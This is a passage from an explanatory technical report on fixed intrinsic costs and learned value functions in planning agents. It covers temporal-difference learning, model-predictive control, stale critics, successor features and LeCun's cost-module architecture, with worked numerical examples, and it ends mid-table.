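# Intrinsic Cost Functions in AI Agents: Fixed Costs and the Learned Value of Future States

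## Background: costs, values and agents that plan

An intrinsic cost function is a component of an artificial agent that scores the agent's situation by a rule that its designers set in advance and learning does not change. Such an agent usually also has a learned estimate of how much cost will follow from the state it is about to enter, and it compares actions by adding the two numbers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published the best-known design of this kind in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes it as a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" beside a trainable "critic" that predicts future intrinsic cost. The underlying ideas are much older and come from optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the lowest-cost way to steer a system, and from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial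 and error against a numerical score.

### States, actions and costs

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces robot decision-making with a robot that delivers parcels around a town. It drives from A to a pickup point B, collects a parcel and carries it to C. The robot's *state* is a description of everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. An *action* is something it can do from that state, like turning left or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

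A *cost*, written c(s,a), is the number the agent incurs for taking action a in state s. The robot might incur a cost of 1 for each minute on the road and 50 for hitting a bollard. A *reward* is a cost with its sign reversed. Control engineers mostly write costs and reinforcement learning researchers mostly write rewards. The two conventions are equivalent, but switching between them can confuse readers because a high value is good when it measures reward and bad when it measures cost.

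The agent tries to minimize the sum of its costs over time. Researchers usually multiply a cost k steps away by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Discounting also keeps the sum finite, so with the same γ, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Discounting is optional for tasks with a definite end. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, allows γ = 1 and assumes a final state in which costs stop, as they would for the robot once the parcel is on the doorstep.

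To evaluate an action before taking it, an agent must predict the action's result. It does this with a *world model*, which takes the current state s and an action a and predicts the next state, s'. Engineers can write a world model by hand for a wheeled vehicle, using its physics, but the agents discussed here usually use a neural network trained on recorded experience. If the outcome is uncertain, the model returns several possible next states with their probabilities, and the agent averages over them.

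### The one-step rule

The *value function* V(s) is the total cost the agent can expect from state s onwards. Control engineers call it the cost-to-go. With it, the agent can score any action by a short formula:

score of a = c(s,a) + γV(s')

The first term is the action's immediate cost. The second is the cost the agent expects afterwards, discounted by one step. The agent scores each available action and takes the one with the lowest score.

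Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is at a corner. It can cut through a goods yard for an immediate cost of 1, but the yard often ends at a locked gate, and V on the far side is 10. Or it can follow the pavement for an immediate cost of 3, to a spot where V is 5. The total is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the yard and 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 for the pavement, so the robot takes the pavement despite its higher immediate cost.

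In a small enough problem, one can compute V exactly by working backwards from the end. Gammelli and colleagues do this for a grid of eight points, a to h, where the aim is to reach h at the lowest total cost, without discounting. Going straight from e to h costs 8, and going from g to h costs 2. A move from f to g costs 3, so f has a value of 3 + 2 = 5. A move from d to e also costs 3, so d has a value of 3 + 8 = 11 at first. On the next pass, the value of e drops because the route through f and g costs less than the direct one, even though it takes three moves instead of one. The value of d then drops too. When the values stop changing, each equals the cost of the best route from that point to h, and the one-step rule follows that route without further search.

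This procedure is based on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in which the value of a state equals the lowest score of any action available there. Solving it means visiting every possible state, which is easy with eight grid points but infeasible for a robot whose state includes a camera image. In practice, designers replace the exact V with an approximation, and how close the rule comes to the best action then depends on how good the approximation is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and Bertsekas points out that its architecture closely resembles the one control engineers had long used in industry. Both look several steps ahead before using the estimate.

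### Learning the value function

The usual way to learn V from experience is *temporal-difference learning*. The agent keeps a current guess for each state. Each time it moves from s to s' and pays a cost c, it compares its old guess for s with a slightly better-informed one, namely the cost it has just paid plus the discounted guess for s'. Then it shifts the old guess part of the way:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[c + γV(s') − V(s)]

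Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive fraction, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the robot's current guess for the corner is 6. It takes the pavement, incurs a cost of 3, and arrives where its guess is 5. The better-informed figure for the corner is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so the robot's guess was too low, with an error of 1.5. With η = 0.2, the new guess is 6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 6.3. The next time the robot turns into the street that leads to this corner, it will use 6.3 instead of 6 to update its guess for that street. Over many trips, the correction spreads backwards along the route. The robot can make these updates before it finishes a delivery.

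Although the agent corrects one guess using another, its guesses converge on the true expected costs if the policy stays the same, the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The guarantees are weaker when a neural network replaces the table. A network also returns a number for any state, including *out-of-distribution* states, which are unlike those it trained on, and that number may be badly off.

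In principle, V adds no preferences to those in c, because it is a forecast of c. If c assigns no cost to scratching parked cars, an accurately learned V will assign a cost to a scratch only if it leads to something else that c does assign a cost to.

### Three distinctions

Three questions about a cost function are separate: whether the designers wrote it or training produced it, whether its output concerns the present moment or costs still to come, and whether it applies to everything the agent does or only to the current task. For the delivery robot, every combination of answers is possible. The LeCun design makes it easy to assume that a fixed function is also immediate and general, and that a learned one is also about the future and specific to the task, because its fixed part scores immediate discomfort and its learned part predicts what comes later.

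| | Scores the present | Scores the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, general** | A charge for each bump on the contact sensor | A formula that turns remaining charge into hours before the battery dies |
| **Fixed, task-specific** | A charge for each minute past the promised delivery time | Straight-line distance to this customer's door |
| **Learned, general** | A network that learned from pedestrians' complaints how badly the robot is blocking the way | A value function for battery costs that learned from all past errands |
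| **Learned, task-specific** | A network that learned to spot whether this customer's cake is sliding in its box | A value function that learned from earlier runs to this address |

The complaints network is a learned function that scores the present. It takes the current camera image and returns a number, without making a forecast. Its designers may use it as the immediate cost c, but c is then learned rather than fixed and has all the weaknesses of a learned function, including unreliable scores on scenes unlike its training images.

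Straight-line distance is the opposite case, a fixed function that scores the future. Bertsekas notes that the future term in the one-step rule can be "simple and primitive", particularly when the agent plans several steps before using it. Designers can also solve a simplified version of the problem beforehand and use its cost function as the estimate. They give up accuracy by using a fixed function. Straight-line distance will be wrong whenever a river is in the way, whereas a learned estimate will come to account for the river after enough trips to the bridge. But the formula is just as simple in a town the robot has never seen, and anyone can work out what it will return there.

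An agent can also apply a fixed cost function to future states that its world model predicts, so that it counts the cost of a collision before it happens. The function stays fixed, but its result is only as good as the prediction. If a robot's model fails to predict a bollard in its path, the robot will compute a collision cost of zero and drive into the bollard.

A fixed cost function is a rule that stays the same, though its output can vary. For example, a fixed rule could assign twice the cost to climbing a hill when the battery is under a fifth full. Hunger works in much the same way, and Gershman (2025) observes in *Subjective functions* that it can be treated as a property of the agent or as part of the state the agent faces, depending on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. A rule can also stay fixed while the agent's goal changes. Gershman considers a reward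 that is 1 when the agent reaches its goal state and 0 otherwise. The formula never changes, but the agent can set a new goal, which changes the states that earn the reward.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. Because their goals differ, the skiers perceive the scene differently, consider different actions and find different outcomes rewarding. In an artificial agent, a *task cost* plays the role of such a goal. It expresses the current assignment and lasts only as long as that assignment.

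### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has two meanings in this literature, which has caused much confusion. In psychology, an activity is intrinsically motivating if people do it for its own sake, as they do puzzles. In engineering, an intrinsic signal is often just one that arises inside the agent.

Recent definitions lean one way or the other. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and not on hidden properties of the environment. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stays closer to the psychologists' definition. There, extrinsic reward relates directly to the assigned task, while intrinsic reward is often separate from any particular task and encourages generally useful behaviour such as exploration. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently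 with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about training language models to reason, intrinsic reward is whatever reward the learner assigns to its own experience, such as a bonus for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the correct tags. That bonus is hard to see as something wanted for its own sake, because its purpose is to help the answer pass an automatic checker.

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argue that the "inside the agent" meaning cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward, because every reward signal arises inside the agent. Food lies outside an animal, but the signal that makes food rewarding comes from circuits in the animal's brain and depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. They conclude that the difference is one of degree. The signals people call extrinsic, such as the reward from eating, are connected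 more directly to survival and reproduction than the ones they call intrinsic, such as the pleasure of play.

The objection is sound if being computed inside the agent is all that makes a cost intrinsic. It is weaker against the definition used here, which adds a second condition. In this report, an *intrinsic cost* is computed by a function inside the agent that the designers fixed and that learning does not change. The penalty for bumps qualifies, although avoiding bollards is not an activity done for its own sake. A curiosity bonus also qualifies if its formula stays fixed, even when one of its inputs, such as the error of the world model's last prediction, comes from a part of the agent that learns. The complaints network does not qualify while it is still learning, even though it is inside the robot. *Intrinsic motivation* keeps its wider sense of behaviour driven by signals inside the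 agent, especially curiosity, when there is no assigned task.

### Pain and the dentist's waiting room

Animals have something like both functions. Psychologists call food, water and the like *primary rewards*, because the response to them is largely innate, and they call money a *secondary reward*, because it becomes rewarding through association with primary ones. Barto and colleagues map this onto reinforcement learning. The reward function corresponds to primary reward, which evolution hard-wired, and the value function is the basis of secondary reward, in which a learned prediction comes to act as a reward itself. Pain works the same way with the sign reversed. A dentist's waiting room does not hurt, yet people who have had a tooth drilled may dread sitting there, because the immediate cost is close to zero but the learned value, here a prediction of future cost, is high. Neuroscientists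 think that dopamine neurons signal the gap between expected and received reward, as Gershman notes, which makes this signal a candidate for the temporal-difference error. Innate rewards may include more than food and the avoidance of pain. Children explore their surroundings very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with being fed, and Barto and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution built in curiosity too. Innate responses also depend on circumstances. As Molinaro and Collins remark, a juicy burger may have little appeal just after a heavy meal.

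## Adding a fixed cost to a learned value in one decision

In the one-step rule, the fixed cost covers a single moment, and everything after it depends on a learned estimate that may be wrong. Agents that plan usually reduce this dependence by predicting several steps with the world model before they use the estimate. This method is called *model-predictive control*. The agent plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, checks the resulting state and plans again. The learned estimate, or *critic*, covers everything after the last planned step.

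The number of steps in the plan is the *horizon*, H. With H = 3, the agent scores a plan of three actions like this:

score = c(s₀,a₀) + γc(s₁,a₁) + γ²c(s₂,a₂) + γ³V(s₃)

The present state is s₀, and the world model predicts the other three states. When H = 1, the formula reduces to the one-step rule.

### The planning loop

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of this kind for a simulated heavy truck on a three-lane highway, where other drivers react to the truck. At each step, the controller reads the truck's speed and lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It predicts where those vehicles will go by assuming each keeps its lane and current acceleration. It then evaluates combinations of accelerating, braking and changing lane by adding up a cost for each.

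The designers wrote this cost by hand. Its seven terms penalize straying from a reference speed, accelerating or braking, starting a lane change, starting another one too soon, driving in the left lanes, leaving too small a gap and colliding, which carries the largest penalty. The controller adds the critic's estimate for the final state to the cost of each candidate plan. It carries out only the first action of the plan with the lowest total, then measures the traffic again, so it corrects a wrong guess about another driver before the truck has acted on much of it.

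The critic is a neural network that Hamze and colleagues trained beforehand. Its reward was the same seven-term cost with the sign reversed, and the critic used the planner's discount factor. With a different cost or discount factor, the planner would be adding two quantities that measure different things.

The truck has few enough options for the controller to search them all on a grid, but a humanoid robot has too many, so its planner has to sample. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) describes a version in which the agent draws many random action sequences, scores each one and takes an average that gives much more weight to the better sequences. It then draws the next batch around that average and repeats the process. TD-MPC2, a planning agent that several recent papers build on, does six rounds with 512 sequences and plans only three steps ahead, according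 to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026). As *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) explains, agents of this family learn the immediate reward as well as the world model and the critic, so their score, unlike the truck controller's, contains no fixed cost.

### What a longer horizon or a better critic buys

Hamze and colleagues ran each version of the truck controller for 100 episodes with noisy sensors. The table gives the average cost per step and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

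| Steps planned | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 1,475 (0%) |
| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 329 (0%) |
| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 1,872 (1%) |

When it plans one step ahead without a critic, the controller minimizes only the immediate cost. Braking raises that cost and its benefit comes later, so the truck held its reference speed until it hit something. Either adding a critic or planning one more step (0.4 seconds of driving) eliminated the collisions.

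The rest of the table is weaker evidence. Costs varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,488 around a mean of 329 at three steps with a critic. The best horizon also changed with the conditions. When Hamze and colleagues removed the sensor noise, the cost was 257 with two steps and 1,015 with three, the opposite order. The critic didn't save computing time in this case either, since three steps with it took 92 milliseconds and five steps without it took 18.

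*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) shows that if the world model is exact and the critic is wrong by at most ε in any state, the agent's total falls short of the best possible by at most 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 18ε for a horizon of one step, 5.4ε for three and 1.1ε for ten. A longer horizon lowers the limit because the critic's error enters the score only after H rounds of discounting. A better critic reduces ε, which lowers the limit in proportion at any horizon.

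A learned world model also makes errors, which build up as the plan gets longer, so Sikchi and colleagues add a term to the bound that grows with H. Planning further ahead therefore helps as long as the critic is less reliable than the model. These are worst-case limits, and real losses are usually smaller, but experiments show the same pattern. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* describes an experiment that kept TD-MPC2's world model but dropped its critic, scoring plans by their distance from a goal state instead. On two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent did little better than chance with horizons of up to 10 steps and needed horizons of 20 to 50. At those lengths, an agent with direct measurements of the pole's position got back to its usual score of about 900, but an agent that worked from camera images levelled off at about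 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart because its prediction errors compounded.

A critic can also keep an agent from getting stuck. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* tested a simulated humanoid that had to get up from the floor. With a short horizon and no critic, the humanoid quickly sat up and stayed there, because no short sequence of movements from sitting led to anything better. With a critic, it learned to stand up consistently.

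### A worked example

A small example shows how the fixed cost and the learned value interact. A cart is at position x on a track and should be at 0. In each step it moves by u, so its next position is x + u, and the step costs x² + r·u². The first term penalizes distance from 0. The second penalizes movement, and r sets the size of that penalty. Future costs are not discounted.

The value function for this problem has the form V(x) = p·x², where p is a number still to be found. Putting that into the one-step rule gives

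score of u = x² + r·u² + p(x + u)²

The score is lowest where its slope with respect to u is zero, so 2ru + 2p(x + u) = 0, and the best action is

u = −[p/(r + p)]x

In other words, the cart covers the same fraction of the remaining distance in every step. Control engineers call this fraction the *gain*. Putting the best u back into the score gives x² + [rp/(r + p)]x². By the Bellman equation, this must equal p·x², which simplifies to

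p² = p + r

For r = 1, p is about 1.618 and the gain is 0.618. Starting from x = 10, the cart moves 6.18 towards 0, and this step costs 100 + 38.2 = 138.2. The next step moves it 2.36 and costs 20.2. The costs of all the steps add up to 161.8, which matches p × 10². For r = 10, p is about 3.702 and the gain is 0.270. Movement now adds more to the cost, so the cart takes smaller steps, and the total cost is 370.2.

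A real agent would usually have to learn p from experience and would get it slightly wrong, but the error often does little harm. If r = 1 and the learned p is 10% too high, the cart's total cost rises by only about 0.1%, because small changes in the gain near its best value hardly affect the total. This is one reason rough critics work as well as they do.

### Stale critics

A critic can be far more wrong than that even if it was trained correctly. Suppose the cart learned its critic when r was 1, and its designers then raise r to 10 to save battery. The agent can use the new r in its immediate cost at once, but its critic still has p = 1.618. The gain becomes 1.618/(10 + 1.618) = 0.139, about half of what it should be. Starting from x = 10, the cart's total cost is now 460.7, about 24% more than the minimum of 370.2.

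The higher cost of moving should slow the cart, but it slows far too much. The old critic predicts the cost of covering the remaining distance as if r were still 1. Because this prediction is too low, the cart leaves most of the movement for later. At the next step the critic underestimates the remaining cost again, so the cart delays again.

A learned value already includes the fixed cost, at the weights that applied when the agent learned it. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* shows how much of a task a critic can capture. In one test, the humanoid planned 64 steps ahead with no reward for any step along the way, using only the critic's estimate for the last state, and still made consistent progress. Editing the reward formula of such an agent would not change its behaviour until the critic was retrained.

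Planning further ahead reduces the excess cost, because more of the score then uses the new cost. With the stale critic and r = 10, the cart's excess cost falls from 24% with one step of planning to 6% with two, 2% with three and 0.1% with five. However, the cart has a perfect world model, which few agents have. Even a stale critic is better than none in this example. Without a critic, a one-step planner never moves, and a two-step planner has an excess cost of 69%.

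The truck had a milder form of the same problem. Its critic learned from perfect measurements, but the planner had to allow for sensor noise, so it penalized gaps that the critic had learned to treat as wide enough. With a two-step horizon, the cost rose from 257 without noise to 585 with noise and wider gaps, an increase that Hamze and colleagues partly attributed to this mismatch. With a three-step horizon, the wider gaps coincided with a lower cost, so the mismatch did not always dominate.

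Retraining fixes a stale critic, but it takes time, and some designs change their costs constantly. In LeCun's architecture, for example, a configurator sets the weights on the costs for each task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes controllers that adjust their cost weights while they run. These controllers use the same weights for the immediate cost and the cost at the end of the plan, so the two at least change together. But scaling the final cost by hand generally won't give the right value. In the cart example, making r ten times larger makes p only 2.3 times larger.

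The critic can also take the current task as an input. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024) does this for a walking robot, whose critic receives the target speed and turning rate and, on hills, the slope. Without a critic, the robot fell over on flat ground with horizons of 40 or 50 steps and walked with 60 or 70. With the critic, it could follow a figure-of-eight path with a horizon of 40 steps. But the critic has to train on a range of tasks that covers the ones it will be used for.

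### One estimate for each part of the cost

Another remedy is to keep the cost weights out of the forecast. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) starts from an immediate reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features. A cost can be written the same way. For a delivery robot, the features φ might be the minutes and the units of battery that a step uses, and the weights w would be the cost per minute and the cost per unit. The cost of the step is then c = φ·w, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

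The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. Since the total is a sum of weighted sums, the weights can come outside:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

Here ψ, the *successor features*, is the expected discounted total of each feature. The agent learns ψ by temporal-difference learning, treating each feature in turn as the cost. ψ is therefore measured in minutes and battery units, and doesn't include the cost assigned to each unit.

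Suppose the robot has learned that the hill road to its next customer takes 12 minutes and 9 units of battery, while the canal path takes 20 minutes and 4 units. If each minute and each unit of battery adds 1 to the cost, the road's cost is 12 + 9 = 21 and the canal path's is 20 + 4 = 24, so the robot takes the road. When its battery runs low, each unit of battery adds 3 instead. The road's cost becomes 12 + 27 = 39 and the canal path's becomes 20 + 12 = 32, so the robot takes the canal path without any further learning.

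Barreto and colleagues also keep a library of old policies, each with its own ψ. When the weights change, the agent estimates the value of each action under each stored policy using the new weights, then takes the action with the highest estimate. They call this *generalized policy improvement* and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best one in the library, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the estimates are off by up to ε. A further theorem limits the gap to the best possible policy for the new task, and this limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has already learned a policy.

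Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent collected objects on the way to a goal. The objects belonged to three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another agent that also reused old policies, and that agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary reinforcement learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions and improved on eight others as well. The researchers had supplied the distances to all twelve targets as features, which makes the improvement on the other eight less surprising.

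Their motivating example was an animal whose taste for food and water changes as it gets hungry or thirsty. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, develop this into a model of the brain. Each drive i has its own reward and its own value function Vᵢ, which learns from its own temporal-difference error. When the animal has to choose, it adds the values up, weighted by its current needs mᵢ:

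V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The best evidence that animals do something like this comes from an experiment with rats and salt. The rats learned that one lever came with pleasant sugar juice and another with extremely salty water, which they disliked. Researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never experienced. The rats approached the salt lever immediately, before tasting salt in their new state. This is hard to explain with a single learned value, because the salt lever's value would stay negative until the rat tasted the salt again and liked it. In the model of Millidge and colleagues, the rat keeps a separate forecast of how much salt the lever brings, and salt deprivation changes only the weight on that forecast, from negative to positive.

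Because the weights apply when the agent chooses, its behaviour can change as soon as its needs do. Millidge and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one that also learns a separate value for each drive, but multiplies the rewards by the current needs during learning. Its learned values therefore depend on the old needs, and the animal would have to taste the salt again before its behaviour changed.

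Rats could also switch to seeking salt by imagining the consequences with a world model, so the behaviour does not prove that they use reward bases. Millidge and colleagues reply that fruit flies also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs and have no cortex, where many researchers think such planning takes place. They also looked at recordings of dopamine neurons, which in the standard account all signal the same overall error. The responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended on whether the expected reward was juice or banana. This fits the model, but all 19 neurons came from one monkey.

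Reward bases need little memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three objects, the agent stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers. An older method, the successor representation, stores predictions of future visits to every square from every square, so it needed 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers to do about equally well. The successor representation can handle any new reward function, however, while reward bases work only for weighted sums of drives specified beforehand. This restriction may be acceptable for an agent with a fixed list of built-in drives.

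Combining values is safer than combining actions. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by one of the inventors of reward bases, also suggests blending whole policies. A commenter objected that a driver at a junction may have reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right, but should not steer somewhere in between. An agent that adds up each option's values and then picks one option avoids this problem.

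### Each estimate assumes a policy

With both successor features and reward bases, a forecast of minutes or salt depends on what the agent will do later, so it applies to the policy the agent was following when it made the forecast. New weights usually call for a new policy, which limits both methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), successor features allow an agent to evaluate a given policy on a new task without further learning. Finding the best policy for that task is harder.

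The cart can keep separate estimates of the expected totals of x² and u². Under the policy it learned at r = 1, these are 1.171x² and 0.447x², which add up to the original value of 1.618x². When r rises to 10, the reweighted value is (1.171 + 10 × 0.447)x² = 5.643x², but the correct value is 3.702x². The estimate is too high because it is still based on the old policy, under which the cart covers 62% of the remaining distance in every step. Using it in the one-step rule gives a gain of 0.361, so the cart moves too fast, whereas the stale critic made it move too slowly. Splitting the estimate reduces the excess over the lowest possible total cost from 24% to 5%.

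Millidge and colleagues write that their model instantly gives the *optimal* value function for new needs. Their derivation does not support this in general because it assumes that the policy stays the same, a condition *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* states explicitly. In their simulated room, agents of both kinds still needed some retraining whenever a different object became valuable. They attribute this to imprecise learning, but the change of policy would also make retraining necessary.

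The error can be much larger than 5% when the best behaviour changes completely. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) trained an agent on a 10 × 10 grid and moved the goal from corner to corner. When the agent went back to exploring at random after each move, successor features worked well, and it reached the goal in 34.5 steps on average, against 99.5 for a standard method. When it kept a constant, moderate level of exploration, it learned the first goal but ran out of time on the others. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that old successor features can serve only as a starting point for learning the new task. But their agent kept a single ψ, so unlike the agent of Barreto and colleagues, it could not choose among several old policies. Having several policies reduces the error to the extent that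 one of them suits the new goal.

Planning agents face a version of this problem even when the cost never changes. To save computation, Sikchi and colleagues train the critic on a simple policy network, the *actor*, while the planner chooses the actual behaviour. The critic therefore estimates the value of following the actor after the last planned step, but it learns from situations the planner brought about. They found that this mismatch can destabilize learning, so they keep the planner's choices close to the actor's. The planner that *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses as its baseline still has this arrangement, with the estimate at the end of the plan based on the action the actor would choose there.

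Newer methods try to make the forecast depend on the task or on the actions. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses *universal successor features*, in which one network takes the weights as an input and returns both a policy for those weights and the successor features of that policy. The agent then no longer has to evaluate new goals using policies learned for old ones, provided that the network generalizes to weights it was not trained on. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features* (2023) predicts the total of each feature for a given sequence of actions, so the forecast is largely independent of any one policy. Because this method does not predict one step at a time, errors do not compound as they do in a world model, but the network has to generalize to action sequences that were not in its training data.

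## LeCun's intrinsic cost module and trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that proposes an architecture but does not present a working system. LeCun wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared before in some form. He wanted a machine that learns about the world mostly by watching it, as infants do, and therefore needs few dangerous trials. He also wanted its behaviour to come from objectives inside the agent instead of an external reward.

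### The modules and the two modes

The architecture has six modules, one of which, the cost module, has two parts.

| Module | What it does | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state from sensor readings | Yes |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow a sequence of actions | Yes |
| Cost: intrinsic cost | Scores the immediate discomfort of a state | No |
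| Cost: critic | Predicts later intrinsic cost and can measure progress towards a subgoal | Yes |
| Short-term memory | Stores states with their times and costs | It holds the critic's training data |
| Actor | Proposes actions, by planning or by habit | Its habits do |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | LeCun leaves the method open |

The agent can choose an action in two ways. In the slower one, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the agent uses model-predictive control, as the truck controller did. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the cost module scores each state that the world model predicts, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total. The total is generally a plain sum over the predicted states, without discounting:

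F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + C(s₃) + …

LeCun made every module *differentiable*, so the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. The actor can then improve a plan by adjusting it in the direction that lowers the cost. Suppose the cart from the earlier example is at x = 10 and a state costs x². After a movement u, the next state costs (10 + u)². Before the cart moves, the actor starts with u = 0, where the slope of this cost is 20, and lowers u by a tenth of that, to −2. The slope there is 16, so the next step takes u to −3.6, and after more steps u settles at −10.

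LeCun points out that in most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. The agent has no access to the reward function, so it has to estimate its gradient by trying actions and observing the rewards. An agent with its own cost function can calculate the cost's gradient, and it can score states it has only predicted. He therefore considers his design closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning.

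The cart now covers the whole distance in one step instead of moving gradually, because LeCun's intrinsic cost has no term like the earlier r·u², which penalized the movement itself. His intrinsic cost takes only a state as input, either the present one or one that the world model predicts, so a cost on actions is a variant of his design. Some of his examples come close to a cost on actions, such as a cost on excessive power consumption, which fits his design if the robot's state includes a reading of its power draw.

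In the faster mode, Mode-1, a policy network turns the current state directly into an action. The agent trains this network to copy actions it planned in Mode-2, so a skill that once needed planning becomes a habit. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. Mode-1 chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module, so the intrinsic cost affects habits only through the plans that the network copied. If the delivery robot learned to make a turn on dry pavement, Mode-1 would not check the cost of making the same turn on ice.

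### What the cost module adds up

The cost of a state, which LeCun calls its *energy*, has a fixed part and a trainable part, and each part is a weighted sum:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, and each ICᵢ is one drive. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can emphasise different drives and subgoals at different times.

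For a robot, LeCun suggests drives that resemble pain, hunger and instinctive fear. They would respond to excessive force, to dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, and to a low battery. A legged robot could also have a drive that lowers the cost when the robot stands up, which would encourage it to learn to walk. He also suggests curiosity and social drives, such as finding human company pleasant.

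LeCun argues that writing an objective is much simpler than writing a behaviour and works better when conditions change. A programmer could tell a delivery robot to return to its depot whenever the battery falls to 20%, but that rule fails on a day when the depot is shut. If low charge instead carries a cost, the robot can look for another socket.

The critic forecasts the intrinsic cost and lets the configurator direct the agent towards a subgoal. One of LeCun's examples is a trained network that measures how far a scene is from having a nut on a screw. Subgoals also connect the levels of a long plan. If a commuter plans to reach the station and then catch a train, being at the station becomes a condition for the level below, where a cost module measures how far each predicted state is from meeting it. LeCun also suggests that an agent could infer an objective by watching experts and add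 it to the critic.

These additions make the trainable cost more than a value function. A value function that accurately predicts the intrinsic cost adds no new preferences, but a cost based on a subgoal does. For example, none of the agent's built-in drives assigns a cost to a loose nut, so an agent that tightens one is following a preference that came from the configurator and the critic.

According to LeCun, the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or outside modification, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not describe how the collapse would happen, but it could happen if training were able to adjust the pain function to lower the agent's energy. The simplest solution would be a function that returns zero everywhere, which would leave the robot with no reason to avoid a fire.

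### Training the critic

The critic learns from records of the agent's past. At each time t, the intrinsic cost module stores three things in the memory: the time, the state and the intrinsic energy of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the energy from k steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

(IC(sₜ₊ₖ) − TC(sₜ))²

Suppose a delivery robot enters an underpass at noon, when its intrinsic cost is 0, and scrapes the wall a minute later, when its cost is 6. The critic is trained to predict the 6 from the noon state. After enough similar trips, it predicts a high cost as soon as the robot sees the underpass. LeCun suggests that fear may come from a brain structure like the critic, which fits the dread a patient feels in a dentist's waiting room.

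A critic of this kind predicts the cost at one later moment, whereas the value function V is the total of all later costs. LeCun presents this critic as the simplest scenario and mentions predicting discounted future costs as a more complex one. The memory can also hold states that the world model predicted but the agent never observed. These states give the critic more training data but contain the world model's errors. If some come from plans that the agent rejected, the critic also learns the consequences of actions the agent would not take.

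Changing the weights causes another problem, because the memory stores the energy as a single number that the module calculated with the weights u at the time. If the configurator later triples the weight on battery use, the old records still reflect the old weight, and a critic trained on them is out of date in the same way as the cart's. The design could accommodate a fix. The memory could store the cost of each drive separately, each submodule of the critic could forecast one drive, and the configurator could set each v equal to the matching u. The critic would then work like the reward bases of Millidge and colleagues, but its forecasts would still assume the old policy.

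### Counting later costs twice

Taken literally, the formulas count some costs more than once. Suppose a plan leads through three states with intrinsic costs of 0, 0 and 6, with no costs after that. All the weights are 1, and the critic predicts the next state's intrinsic cost perfectly.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost, IC | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
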